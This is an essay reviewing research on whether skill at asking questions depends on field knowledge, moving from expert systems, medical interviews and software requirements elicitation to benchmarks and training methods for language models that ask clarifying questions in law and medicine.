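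MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, was a forerunner of the AI systems that now take medical histories. It advised doctors on severe bacterial infections using several hundred rules from specialists. One rule, for example, classified round bacteria that grew in chains and reacted to a certain stain in a certain way as probably streptococcus. The program chose its questions by working backwards from its goal. To recommend a drug, it had to identify the organism, and for that it needed the shape and the stain result. If no rule could work out the shape, it asked the doctor. It therefore asked only for information that one of its rules required.

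The researchers later removed the medical rules and kept the procedure for working backwards and asking questions as a separate program called EMYCIN. Others added rules about lung function or structural engineering and used it to generate questions about those subjects. This supports generalists in one respect, because the method of asking was general. But EMYCIN could not generate questions without rules, and for each new field somebody had to get those rules from a specialist.

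Even with a single question, a novice may know what to ask but not how to interpret the answer. *Effect of Supervised Students' Involvement on Diagnostic Accuracy in Hospitalized Medical Patients* describes a study of 341 people who had fainted. Of every 100 whose fainting came from the heart, 95 had a history of heart disease, as did 55 of every 100 who had fainted for some other reason. A receptionist could ask, "Have you ever had heart disease?" as well as a cardiologist could. But she might be alarmed by a yes and give little weight to a no, although the no is more informative: the absence of heart disease excluded a cardiac cause with 97% accuracy. To be useful to her, the form has to include how to interpret the answer as well as what to ask.

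Defenders of the circularity argument can point out that a script still depends on its author's expertise, but it lets many other people use that expertise. One housing lawyer can write a form in a week that 50 volunteers then use for a year, and the volunteers don't seem to need expertise of their own for ordinary cases.

Checklists work poorly in cases their authors didn't foresee. *Performance Isn't Everything* (Krieger and Martinez, 2012) uses the example of US Airways Flight 1549, which lost both engines to a flock of geese just after take-off in 2009. The first officer began the airline's three-page checklist for the loss of both engines, which assumed that the failure happened at high altitude. He had not finished the first page when the plane reached the Hudson River. Meanwhile, the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, had worked out that they could not reach either nearby airport and had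 decided to land on the river, where boats could rescue the passengers.

Krieger and Martinez conclude that law schools should teach students to reason through problems and not just to follow protocols, whereas the American accident investigators proposed additional checklists for engine failure at low altitude. Both responses make sense, and the second is how scripts usually improve. A bystander may tell an emergency call-taker that a man who has collapsed is breathing when he is only gasping, as people often do after their hearts stop. Asking "Is he breathing normally?" catches more of these cases. But someone had to understand why the old question failed before anyone could improve it, and the call-taker who read it out had no way to know that anything had gone wrong.

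The charity's form would fail in the same way, without anyone noticing. A lodger who shares a kitchen with her landlord would answer every question easily, and the volunteer would write her a letter based on rules for a type of tenancy she almost certainly doesn't have. An author who thought of lodgers could put "Does your landlord live there too?" at the top. For cases nobody thought of, the form could at least tell volunteers to stop and call the lawyer whenever an answer surprises them, but they would need some knowledge of housing to recognize which answers should surprise them.

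### Separating the questions from the answers

None of these studies can show how much of the experts' advantage comes from their questions. Joseph and Patel's specialists, Auclair's students and MacMillan's lawyers were all given the facts. Sherr's solicitors had to ask for them, but he could not compare their questions on the same case. Even studies of how medical students take histories often rely on experts' impressions. For *Observable phenomena that reveal medical students' clinical reasoning ability during expert assessment* (2017), Haring, Cools and colleagues had six physicians watch recordings of 12 student interviews and explain how they were judging the students' reasoning. Physicians who prefer the questions they would have asked will tend to rate other experts highly, whether or not those questions lead to better diagnoses.

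An experiment could separate the two by having one person ask and another decide. Novices and experts would each interview the same standardised patients. The researchers would then hand the transcripts to new novices and new experts, without saying who had asked the questions, and each would make a diagnosis. The results might look like this, with invented figures for the share of correct diagnoses:

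| | Novice decides | Expert decides |
|---|---|---|
| Novice asked the questions | 40% | 60% |
| Expert asked the questions | 50% | 85% |

Here experts who both ask the questions and interpret the answers beat novices who do both by 45 points. Novices given the experts' questions and answers score 10 points higher than novices working alone, and experts given the novices' transcripts score 20 points higher. The other 15 points appear only when experts do both, because some expert questions bring out answers that only an expert can use. With figures like these, a script of questions would help novices a little, and adding instructions for interpreting the answers might help them a lot more.

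Two studies have used parts of this design. In *Assessing clinical reasoning ability in fourth-year medical students* (Lai, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), students took a history as a group and then reasoned about it individually, so everyone in a group worked from the same answers. In *Significance of experts' overall ratings for medical student competence* (Troncon, 2006), examiners gave 36 students separate scores for how they communicated, how completely they questioned the patient, and whether they asked the key questions for that case. Separate scores can identify a student who communicates well but misses the key questions, as a courteous newcomer to housing law might.

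To find out whether skill at asking questions carries over between fields, the researchers would also need people with a lot of practice at it but no medical knowledge. Police detectives or journalists would be better than doctors from another specialty, who share too much training with cardiologists. If cardiologists could diagnose more patients from a detective's transcripts than from those of an untrained member of the public, the detective would have a questioning skill that did not depend on knowing medicine. Comparing the detective's transcripts with a cardiologist's would then show how much the detective still missed.

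## How field knowledge and interviewing skill interact in engineering

Novice engineers don't always know what they need to find out, even though they often work near an expert they can ask. Ahmed and Wallace (2004), in *Understanding the Knowledge Needs of Novice Designers in the Aerospace Industry*, analysed 633 queries between novice and experienced designers and found that the novices were aware of what they needed to know in only 35% of their queries.

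A person can ask a question without being aware of what they need to know, because they can notice one gap in their knowledge and miss the one that matters. Suppose a novice asks which alloy the company used for an earlier bracket, and an experienced designer replies that the alloy was fine but the bracket's shape made it crack. Researchers coding a query like this have to judge what the novice needed, and they might disagree about some queries. We would also want the same figure for experienced designers, who presumably don't always know what they need either.

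If 35% is roughly right, novices in a technical field usually ask without knowing which information would help them, as the circularity argument predicts. But these novices were asking people who knew the field and could redirect a badly chosen question. When the newcomer to housing law asks the tenant about tone, she answers without redirecting him. The novices also probably wanted knowledge of the field more than facts about a particular case, like the students in Miyake and Norman's experiment.

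*Identifying and supporting the knowledge needs of novice designers* (Ahmed and Wallace, 2004) describes a method of supporting novices, based on strategies the researchers observed experienced designers using. In a preliminary evaluation, the method reduced the number of inappropriate questions that novices asked. This is encouraging for a charity that wants to give volunteers a lawyer's form, since the novices didn't have to become experts first. But novices can also ask fewer inappropriate questions by asking fewer questions overall, so it matters whether they asked more good ones.

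Software engineering offers closer comparisons. Requirements analysts interview clients to find out what a piece of software should do before anyone builds it, a process called elicitation. The same analyst may work for a library one month and a laboratory the next, so researchers can have one person ask about both familiar and unfamiliar fields.

### General and specific questions

Hadar, Soffer and Kenzi (2012), in *The role of domain knowledge in requirements elicitation via interviews*, had final-year information systems students interview each other as analyst and client. Two researchers used questionnaires to sort the analysts into those who knew the client's field well and those who didn't. The students playing clients studied a detailed description of the field beforehand.

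*Effect of Domain Knowledge on Elicitation Effectiveness*, by Aranda, Dieste and Juristo, found that students who lacked knowledge of the field asked mostly general questions, while those who had it asked more specific ones. A general question was one an analyst could ask about almost any system, such as how many people would use it and in what roles. A specific question referred to something in the field, such as "What happens when a reader does not return a book on time?" The estimated difference was small, at 0.36 standard deviations.

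Some of that difference may have come from the fields. Hadar and colleagues ran the exercise in two successive years, and in the second, the students who knew the field they were asking about all interviewed about university registration, while the rest interviewed about biomedical experiments. Whatever their general ability, students may find it easier to think of specific questions about registering for courses than about running a laboratory.

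A specific question is also not always a good one. The newcomer could ask a specific question about the boiler and learn nothing about the notice period.

Hadar and colleagues also collected 239 comments from students on how knowing or not knowing the field had affected their interviews. Of these, 222 described benefits of field knowledge, including 107 about how it helped to focus questions. Students without field knowledge were more likely to mention the risk of missing something important. One said that the interview might have missed some processes and "there was no way for me to know it".

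Most of the 17 comments about harmful effects came from students who knew the field. One student skipped questions that seemed trivial and later realised that "I have basically decided the answer for the customer". A housing lawyer could make the same mistake by assuming that a tenant who wants to leave has already found somewhere to go.

### The same analyst in two fields

Aranda and colleagues measured how much analysts found out in interviews. In September 2012, 14 master's students in software engineering in Madrid each interviewed a client about a text-messaging app, which most of them knew well. Three days later, they interviewed the same client about a battery-recycling machine, which almost none of them knew. They had about 30 minutes for each interview and then 90 minutes to write down what they had learned.

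Two academics who had studied the systems played the clients. They gave full answers but didn't volunteer more than the students asked for. The researchers checked each report against a list of about 50 items that described the system, such as its main concepts and the tasks it had to perform. The score was the percentage of these items that appeared in the report.

In January, after a course on requirements engineering, 13 of the students took part again with two new systems. This time the unknown field, stock trading, came first, and the known one, university enrollment, came second. One student missed an interview, leaving 12 for the analysis.

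| Average share of items reported | Known field | Unknown field |
|---|---|---|
| September, client A | 28% | 25% |
| September, client B | 48% | 51% |
| January, client A | 46% | 40% |
| January, client B | 85% | 62% |

Knowing the field had no significant effect in either round alone (p = 0.63 in September and p = 0.30 in January). With the two rounds combined, students reported 7.3 percentage points more in the fields they knew (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 12, p = 0.005).

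We can see from the table where the 7.3 points come from. Let $K$ be the benefit of knowing the field, and $O$ the benefit of having done another interview a few days earlier. In September the known field came first, so the difference between the two fields should be $K-O$. In January it came second, so the difference should be $K+O$. Averaging over the two clients gives

$$K-O\approx 0,\qquad K+O\approx 14.6$$

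so $K$ and $O$ are both about 7.3 points. The combined analysis also gives 7.3 points for the order of the interviews, though that estimate narrowly missed significance.

This calculation assumes that knowledge and practice each had the same effect in September as in January. Aranda and colleagues think it more likely that the students had to learn how to interview before their field knowledge could help them much. If so, knowledge might have added almost nothing in September and as much as 14.6 points in January. University enrolment may also be an easier subject than stock trading. With one class and four systems, we can't tell these explanations apart.

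The choice of client made a much bigger difference. Students who interviewed client B reported 26.7 points more than those who interviewed client A. The interviews with client A were in English, a second language for the client and all but one of the students. Those with client B were in Spanish, everyone's native language. Some of the gap probably comes from language, and some may come from differences between the two groups of students. Even half the gap, though, would exceed the estimated benefit of knowing the field.

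Students also scored 20.9 points higher after the course than before it, but no untrained class did the January interviews for comparison. The students had more practice by then and were asking about different systems.

Interviews averaged about 24 minutes in the known fields and 30 in the unknown fields. Aranda and colleagues mention the common view that analysts who know a field fill in answers for themselves, like Hadar's student who skipped the trivial questions. But the students also reported slightly more in the known fields, so they may simply have needed less time.

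The students were poor judges of what they knew. Ten of the 13 said in January that they were familiar with stock trading, but in later interviews they admitted that they weren't. They had seen it on the news or recognised the type of mobile app. Those who claimed the most familiarity scored the lowest. Someone who feels familiar with a field may therefore have little reason to suspect that their list of possibilities is incomplete.

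### Years of interviewing

If questioning is a general skill that improves with practice, experienced interviewers should do better even in unfamiliar fields. Aranda, Dieste and colleagues tested this in *Effect of Requirements Analyst Experience on Elicitation Effectiveness* by combining 12 small studies they ran between 2007 and 2015. In eight studies, a total of 88 people asked about the battery machine. In the other four, 36 people asked about the messaging app. Most participants were master's students, and 21 were attending a conference on requirements engineering. The participants included the class of 2012, so this evidence overlaps with the earlier experiment. The total of 124 also probably includes some people twice, once for each system.

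These were quasi-experiments, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign analysts different amounts of experience. They used regression to estimate how many points each extra year of one kind of experience added when the other kinds stayed the same.

| Change in score per extra year | Messaging app (29 people) | Battery machine (69 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewing clients | +4.4 | +0.5 |
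| Other requirements work | +2.9 | +0.3 |
| Developing software | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| Any work in industry | −2.6 | −0.5 |

On these estimates, five years of interviewing would add 22 points to an analyst's score for the messaging app but less than 3 for the battery machine. Aranda and colleagues conclude that interviewing experience helps in familiar fields and has no effect in unfamiliar ones.

The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weak. The estimate of 4.4 points has a p-value of 0.08, and the four kinds of experience together did not significantly predict scores for the messaging app. Among the people who asked about the app and reported their interviewing experience, 24 had a year or less and only one had five years or more, so a few people account for most of the apparent benefit.

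The table is also weaker evidence of a difference between the two fields than it appears. The two estimates for interviewing differ by 3.9 points, and the p-value implies a standard error of about 2.4 points for the messaging estimate. Even if we knew the battery figure exactly, the difference would be only about 1.6 standard errors, and statistical significance usually requires about 2.

The finding of no detectable benefit in the unfamiliar field is based on more people, 13 of whom had interviewed for at least five years. It also fits earlier research cited in the study. For example, Pitts and Browne studied 54 professional analysts with an average of 11 years' experience and found almost no relation between an analyst's years of experience and the number of requirements they elicited. Sherr found much the same for solicitors' interviewing techniques.

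Aranda and colleagues noticed that the lowest scores rose with years of requirements work in both fields, and suggest that experience guarantees a minimum standard. They drew this trend by hand. Fewer people had long experience, which left fewer chances of a very low score in that group, so we would expect the minimum to rise somewhat even if experience made no difference.

### What the interaction would mean

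If a larger study confirmed the pattern that interviewing practice helps people only in fields they already know, it would cast doubt on the idea that a skilled interviewer can make up for not knowing a field. The battery machine is the kind of case where interviewing skill would need to do this, and experienced interviewers had no clear advantage over beginners there.

It would also be a problem for anyone who thinks an asker needs only field knowledge. Average scores in the two fields were almost identical, at 26.9% for the messaging app and 26.7% for the battery machine. Most of the people who asked about messaging had little interviewing experience, and knowing the field seems to have helped them little. We would expect this if general strategies work through field knowledge. If so, a charity might get the most from its volunteers by teaching them both some housing law and how to interview,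 and a retired journalist might gain more than a beginner from an afternoon spent learning about leases.

But the topics in these studies are very different from tenancy law or cardiology. The students knew messaging apps from using them, which is unlike a cardiologist's knowledge of the heart. The researchers also simplified the battery machine so that people could understand it from a short interview. An experienced interviewer may have little advantage when the client can explain the whole system in half an hour.

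The clients were also unusually helpful, because they knew everything about the system, could not lie, and never changed their minds. Aranda and colleagues accept that their results apply only to this strict exchange of questions and answers, not to conversations where clients work out what they want as they talk. A real client might say that the machine should sort batteries "properly" and leave the analyst to find out what that means.

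Another problem is that the scoring counted every item equally. A report earned as much for mentioning batteries as for a detailed requirement about how operators enter a delivery, so the score can't measure how much an answer improves a decision. A student who knew messaging apps could also have earned points by writing down something the client never mentioned.

The reports were an imperfect record of what the students had learned. Aranda, Dieste and Juristo (2024), in *Visibility of Domain Elements in the Elicitation Process*, found that analysts recalled much more when asked directly what they had learned than they had put in their reports. Low scores may therefore reflect poor writing as well as poor questions.

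Aranda and colleagues describe a study in which Ferrari and others had 43 people practise interviews in role-play and then look for mistakes in their own and each other's. Afterwards the participants were better at well-defined tasks, such as asking follow-up questions and summarising at the end, but they still left out some questions they should have asked. Training might similarly help the newcomer run a conversation better without teaching them to ask about the fixed term.

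A prepared structure could help with that. In a study by Agarwal and Tanniru, 30 people interviewed someone about how to allocate a company's capital, some with their own questions and some with a structured interview. According to Aranda and colleagues, the structured version was based on a model of business decisions. Inexperienced interviewers who used it drew out more of the rules behind the decisions than experienced interviewers who used their own questions. Like the volunteers with the lawyer's form, they were using someone else's knowledge of the field.

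Prompts that don't depend on the field can also help. Pitts and Browne found that professional analysts obtained more requirements, and covered them more fully, when they used prompts designed to overcome common limits on memory and reasoning. This result supports the generalists, but the client was an online grocery shop, and most analysts already know how people buy groceries.

### When ignorance might help

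In these studies, knowing the field helped a little or made no clear difference. Daniel Berry, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, has argued that ignorance can be an advantage. He noticed that he had done better than expected when he helped write software requirements in two fields he knew very little about.

Berry's explanation is that experts make tacit assumptions that seem too obvious to state. If an analyst and a client are both experts, neither may notice that they are assuming different things. Someone who doesn't share their assumptions may ask a simple question that exposes the disagreement. Niknafs and Berry, in *The impact of domain knowledge on the effectiveness of requirements engineering activities*, trace the idea back to a 1969 software conference, where Burkinshaw recommended having an "intelligent ignoramus" read the documentation but warned that intelligent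 people don't stay ignorant for long. Berry still says that a team needs at least one expert.

An expert may find it hard to act as if she doesn't know the subject. Hadar and colleagues describe experiments by Wiley in which people who knew a lot about a subject got stuck on familiar answers to creative problems. Warning them not to rely on what they knew didn't help when the problem was misleading. Telling the housing lawyer to question her own assumptions might therefore not be enough to make her able to do it. The newcomer doesn't have this difficulty because he doesn't share those assumptions.

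This advantage has a limit, because a naive question can reveal an assumption only if somebody in the conversation can correct it. An experienced landlord could do that, but the tenant may know as little as the newcomer.

Niknafs and Berry tested the related idea that a team which includes someone ignorant of the field produces more good ideas than a team in which everyone knows it. They needed a subject that some people knew and others didn't, with few in between. They tried university admissions in a pilot study, but their student participants all knew too much about it. They settled on word processors that handle English mixed with right-to-left languages such as Hebrew and Persian. People who had grown up with such a language knew the problem well, and few others had thought about it.

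Teams of three heard a half-hour lecture on the subject and then spent half an hour thinking of ideas for such a word processor. Evaluators pooled the ideas from all the teams before judging them, so they wouldn't know which kind of team had produced each one. They decided which ideas were relevant, which were also feasible, and which of those were new.

The first experiment had 19 teams, and a replication brought the total to 40. Accounts of the combined results differ. Niknafs and Berry call them inconclusive but see some support for mixed teams, and conclude that it helps to add a member who doesn't know the subject but has a background in computing. Aranda and colleagues cite Niknafs's doctoral thesis (2014), which analysed the same 40 teams, and report that the mix of knowledge had no significant effect on the number of ideas of any kind. They also report that the most productive teams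 were those where everyone or nobody knew the subject, and that mixed teams almost always produced fewer ideas.

These accounts may be compatible if members ignorant of the domain helped only when they knew about computing. But that conclusion would depend on part of an already small sample, and mixed teams produced less, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. So the experiments provide little reason to think that adding a member ignorant of the domain improves a team.

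These experiments also didn't test interviewing, because nobody questioned a client. The instructions favoured quantity over quality, so an odd idea had no downside, whereas an odd question would have used up some of a client's patience. Berry's claim about revealing questions could still be true, because these teams had no opportunity to ask any.

### Crossing knowledge with training

Researchers could test whether questioning skill depends on field knowledge by recruiting people with no background in either and randomly assigning them to four groups. One group would take a course in questioning, another a course in the field, a third both, and the fourth neither. Everyone would then interview the same clients, played by actors, about problems in that field, which would be much harder than text messaging.

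Tenancy law would suit a similar experiment. Each actor would know the facts of one case, including some that a real tenant wouldn't think to mention, and would reveal those only in answer to a suitable question. The researchers could give each transcript to a housing lawyer, ask her to choose the letter, and score the transcript by how much that letter saved or cost the tenant, rather than by counting items. As in the proposed medical experiment, this would separate asking questions from deciding what to do.

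If questioning is a general skill, the course in questioning should help people about as much whether or not they have studied housing law. If choosing good questions depends on knowing the field, the course should do little for people who haven't studied housing law. If the pattern Aranda and colleagues reported is real, people who took both courses should gain more than the sum of the two courses' separate benefits.

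The study would have to be large. To test whether field knowledge changes the benefit of training, researchers have to compare two differences, and each is uncertain. With $n$ people in each group and scores that vary by a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of that comparison is $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level, the effect has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. Suppose that scores are on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 15 points, similar to the variation among the Madrid students, and that the benefit of training differs by 10 points. Then

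$$n=\left(\frac{2.8\times 2\times 15}{10}\right)^2\approx 71$$

in each group, or about 280 people in all. Aranda and colleagues had usable data from 98 after eight years of experiments. Researchers could manage with fewer people if each one interviewed several clients. They could also make the course in the field an hour long for some people and a month long for others, to see how much housing law a volunteer needs before training in questioning starts to help.

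## Whether language models that know a field ask good questions about it

Knowledge of a field and practice at asking questions about it are easier to study separately in language models than in people. A model can learn a great deal of tenancy law from its training text without ever having interviewed a tenant. People who know a field well have usually spent years questioning others about it, so researchers would need hundreds of volunteers to tell the effects of the two apart.

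If field knowledge is enough to ask good questions, a model that answers well when it has all the facts should also do well when it has to ask for some of them. If asking good questions is a general skill, a model that learns to ask about some subjects should ask better questions about others.

### One missing fact

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested whether models could find the right question when exactly one fact was missing. The model picks its question from a list. In one example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model has to work out how many she has now. It should ask how many she started with, since the number she ate is already given. Each problem consists of variables and the rules that connect them, so a computer can work out which questions are right without anyone having to judge their quality.

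Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the right question more than 80% of the time in school maths problems, but less than half the time in logic puzzles and in planning problems about stacking blocks. The lower scores were still far better than chance, since random guessing would have taken about 6 tries on average in the logic puzzles and about 18 in the planning problems. Models often chose the wrong question even when they could solve the same problem with the missing fact filled in.

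A model solves a logic puzzle by combining the facts it has, but asking the right question also requires it to search for an unknown fact that would settle the answer whether it turned out to be true or false. A model can fail at this search even if it knows every rule. The Battleship players also knew all the rules of their small field and missed the best questions.

These models are now old. The problems also differ from a tenant's request, because the model is given every rule and a complete list of possible questions.

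### Answering without asking

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, compared models' answers to complete questions with their answers when they had to ask for missing details. They had a language model remove some details, or make them vague, in existing test questions on maths, medicine, science and general reasoning. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and sudden chest pain became a question about "a patient" with chest pain. The model being tested could then question a simulated user, played by another language model, who revealed a detail only when asked.

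On average across the four sources, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about 93% of the complete questions correctly, and GPT-4.1 about 82%. When details were missing, their scores fell to 57% and 50%. Both models recovered all the missing details in only about 12% of conversations.

So Gemini was right in more than 40% of cases without recovering everything on the list. Presumably it guessed well in some of these cases, and in others the missing detail didn't matter. When the researchers audited 50 of the altered questions, they found that a few listed details that weren't decisive. The fall in accuracy is therefore a better measure of the harm than the number of details a model missed.

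A model may fail to ask because it doesn't know what to ask, or because it doesn't try. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* that models rarely try. They made vaguer versions of real requests to a commercial AI assistant. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points might become "Help me work on this article". GPT-5.4 asked a question for 11% of the vaguest requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 4%. Larger models weren't consistently more likely to ask.

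The researchers then told one model, Qwen3.5-27B, to ask when it needed more information. It asked questions about 47% of the vaguest requests, up from 2%, but also about 43% of the requests that were already complete. The instruction made it ask more often but did little to help it tell which requests needed a question.

### Clients with legal problems

The most useful recent evidence comes from law. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 432 pairs of consultations from real Chinese civil judgments. The client mentions the facts that decided the dispute in one version and leaves them out in the other. The model has to predict whether the court supported, partly supported or dismissed each of the client's claims.

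People leave such facts out. In a pilot study, 16 undergraduates, eight of them law students, read about a case for two minutes and then described it from memory as if asking for legal advice. The law students included 87% of the key details and the other students included 68%, although their descriptions were nearly as long. With groups this small, these figures are only rough estimates.

The table shows how closely three models' predictions agreed with the courts. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Mistaking a dismissed claim for a supported one lowers the score more than a smaller error does.

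| What the model had | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete account, no questions | 0.431 | 0.428 | 0.357 |
| Answers to its own questions, up to three rounds | 0.518 | 0.479 | 0.428 |
| All the key facts from the start | 0.646 | 0.623 | 0.592 |

If a model asked perfectly and made full use of the answers, its score in the second row would match the third. Claude Opus 5 recovered about 40% of the score it lost by having an incomplete account, Gemini 3.8 Flash 30%, and GPT-5.6 Sol 26%. So knowing enough law to predict a verdict from the full facts was not enough for these models to get those facts by asking. Newer models have since come out and may not have the same difficulty.

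Zhang and colleagues also used the models' own questions to prepare two kinds of conversation in advance, one in which the questions drew out the missing facts and one in which they did not.

| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that drew out the missing facts | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.488 |
| Questions that missed them | 0.386 | 0.373 | 0.303 |

In prepared conversations that brought out the right facts, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.557, 0.039 higher than when it conducted the interview freely but 0.089 lower than when it had a complete account. On these figures, failing to obtain the facts explains about 30% of its remaining shortfall, and about 37% for the other two models. The rest may come from how the models used the answers. This split is only approximate, because the prepared conversations also presented the facts differently from the complete accounts,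 and a reply to one question may contain less detail than a full story.

All three models did worse after asking irrelevant questions than after asking none. In theory, an extra question can't hurt when there is no penalty for asking, because a model can ignore a useless answer, but these models failed to do so. The study doesn't explain why, but a longer conversation might make a model more likely to respond as if it had enough information. A person could easily make the same mistake and feel well informed after asking about irrelevant details.

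The study also tested noticing a gap separately from asking about it. When told to ask only if necessary, the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 0.72 at telling complete accounts from incomplete ones, where guessing would score about 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The researchers then required models to ask about every incomplete account. A model passed if, within two rounds, it asked at least one relevant question that the known facts could answer. Even by this lenient standard, Claude Opus 5 passed in only 74% of cases. Models had the most trouble with disputes about a sum of money, perhaps because these depend on many small figures and it is hard to see which one is missing.

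### Getting the facts and using them

Clients can also be wrong about their own cases. For *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 25 legal experts therefore rewrote 461 Chinese and American court cases in two versions, one with what the client believes and one with what the court found. A language model plays the client using the first version. The model under test can ask the client up to ten questions and then writes a legal memo. Other language models score the interview and the memo separately, using checklists from the experts. On a sample of 422 checklist items, their scores agreed with human lawyers' scores about 96% of the time.

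| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | LegalOne-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts of the case collected | 84% | 73% | 20% |
| Experts' listed questions asked | 58% | 36% | 10% |
| Legal issues dealt with in the memo | 54% | 35% | 5% |

GPT-5.5 had the best overall result for legal reasoning of the 26 models tested. Like Claude Opus 4.7, it collected a much larger share of the facts than the share of the experts' questions it asked, so clients must have volunteered some facts or revealed them when answering other questions. Collecting all the facts therefore doesn't prove that a model asked good questions.

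In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 collected 95% of the facts and claimed nothing that the conversation didn't support, but its memo addressed none of the legal issues on the experts' list. The model built its analysis on the client's belief that the employer had underpaid them, without first checking whether a contract or company policy promised the bonus. The newcomer to housing law makes a similar mistake with the tenant's letter, but the model knows far more law than he does.

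Across the 26 models, better information gathering went with better legal reasoning, at a correlation of 0.94. This doesn't show which ability produced which, because stronger models tend to be better at nearly everything, including following instructions and keeping track of a conversation. A defender of the circularity argument therefore can't use the correlation alone to show that legal knowledge produced both.

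LegalOne-8B, a small model specialised in Chinese law, came last at both, but this doesn't clearly separate them. Half of its score depended on American law, and it often made claims in its memos that the client hadn't supported, so it may have been poor at long consultations. It did better in the LexPilot tests, which used only Chinese law. With all the facts, it predicted verdicts about as well as Kimi K3, a leading general model. When the models were given an incomplete account and had to ask questions, LegalOne-8B recovered 19% of the performance it had lost, and Kimi K3 recovered 29%. LegalOne-8B was better than Kimi K3 at noticing that something was missing but slightly worse at asking a useful question about it. The differences are small, but they suggest that models with similar legal knowledge can differ in how well they ask.

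### A better procedure for the same model

If a model has knowledge that it doesn't use when choosing questions, a better procedure might help it use that knowledge. *INFOGATHERER* (2026) describes one and tests it on incomplete versions of American bar exam and medical exam questions. The procedure searches legal or medical texts for passages about each possible answer and has a language model build a network of the facts that would count for or against that answer. It then asks the user about the unknown fact that should reduce its uncertainty most. It stops when one answer seems at least 85% likely or after 15 rounds.

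With gpt-5-nano as the underlying model, the procedure identified the right answer in 66.5% of the legal cases, compared with 17.1% when a simple prompt let the same model choose whether to ask or answer. In medicine the figures were 69.3% and 41.6%. The size of the legal gain is suspicious because the simple prompt scored below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing on bar exam questions, which have four options each. Part of the gain may therefore come from correcting something unusual about the simple prompt.

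The method also had access to reference texts, so its advantage could have come from the field knowledge in them. To test this, the researchers replaced the texts with reference material that gpt-5-nano wrote itself. The success rate in law fell only slightly, to 64.1%, though the method needed about eight rounds of questions instead of six. In medicine, the success rate rose to 74.6%. The model therefore already had much of the knowledge it needed, and the method got it to use that knowledge when choosing questions.

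Asking more questions didn't have the same effect. The researchers also tried MediQ, a 2024 method that keeps asking questions until the model rates its confidence high enough. It asked more questions than any other method, about nine per legal case, but succeeded in only 27.2% of cases. A model's confidence can rise because its judgments keep agreeing with each other, even when the answers have added little information.

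The same procedure helped in law and medicine, which is good evidence for a general way of using knowledge. But the exam listed the possible answers, whereas a housing lawyer has to realise for herself that the tenant might need a surrender instead of a notice.

### Rewarding good questions

A model can also learn to ask without an outside procedure. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as follows:

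1. A language model takes a question with a known answer, removes or blurs some of the details, and lists what it changed.
2. The model in training sees the altered question and decides whether to ask something or answer. A simulated user replies to its questions.
3. Another language model acts as judge, comparing each question with the list of missing details and the final answer with the known one.
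4. The model makes eight attempts at each problem. Training makes the choices in its better-scoring attempts more likely and those in its worse attempts less likely.

Before the last turn, a model earns 1 point for a question that covers everything on the list and 0.8 points for one that covers only part of it. It loses 0.8 points for a question that covers nothing on the list and 2 points for answering too early. On the last turn, it earns 1 point for a correct answer, loses 1 for a wrong answer, and loses 2 for asking another question.

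These rewards don't measure the value of a question. A model earns points for asking about a listed detail even if no possible reply would change its answer. It also loses 2 points for answering early when it could have answered correctly. We would expect such training to produce a model that asks too often, and there are signs that it did. On a set of tasks from another benchmark, the untrained model answered every clear request directly, and the trained one did so only 62.5% of the time. (The published rates for clear requests are all whole eighths, so there may have been only eight of them.)

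The training worked on the problems it was meant for. When details were missing, the model's accuracy rose from 33% to 62%, and the share of conversations in which it recovered every missing detail rose from 21% to 68%.

*ALFA* (2025) instead defines a good clinical question by several attributes and trains a model on preferences between questions. Its developers present it as a recipe for any field, but, as with EMYCIN, someone has to adapt it to each new field, here by choosing the attributes by hand. People also found the questions hard to rank, and some complained that none were good or that all were acceptable.

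The training method in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* uses questions from a stronger model that is given the missing details. The stronger model proposes several questions at each point in a conversation. The model in training, which doesn't have those details, learns to prefer the questions that reveal more information at once or lead to a better answer later.

After this training, Qwen3.5-27B asked clarifying questions for 91% of the vaguest requests and only 5% of the complete ones, so it told them apart much better than the prompted version did. Its final answers also covered more of what users wanted. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score rose from 0.38 to 0.67 for the vaguest requests and from 0.49 to 0.64 for requests that left out only the person's goal. But it also rose from 0.58 to 0.74 for complete requests, although the model rarely asked questions about those, so some of the improvement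 must come from writing fuller answers. Fuller answers could account for all of the improvement on requests that lacked only a goal, since scores for those rose by about as much as scores for complete requests.

Another approach uses disagreement between models as a sign that a question is needed. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) has several models answer the same request and groups the answers by meaning. If the answers differ widely, the request probably needs clarifying, and the best question is the one that makes the answers agree most once the user has replied. This means people don't have to label good questions. But models that lack the same knowledge may all give the same wrong answer, as three newcomers might all write the tenant a one-month letter. To catch some of these cases, a separate model checks whether the request lacks essential information, which itself requires knowledge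 of what is essential.

### Trying the skill on new material

Zhao and colleagues trained their model on questions in maths and medicine, then tested it on two sets it had not been trained on, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and BBH (assorted reasoning puzzles).

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Science: correct, complete questions | 31% | 50% |
| Science: correct, details missing | 9% | 46% |
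| Science: all missing details recovered | 15% | 84% |
| Puzzles: correct, complete questions | 51% | 76% |
| Puzzles: correct, details missing | 44% | 61% |
| Puzzles: all missing details recovered | 30% | 63% |

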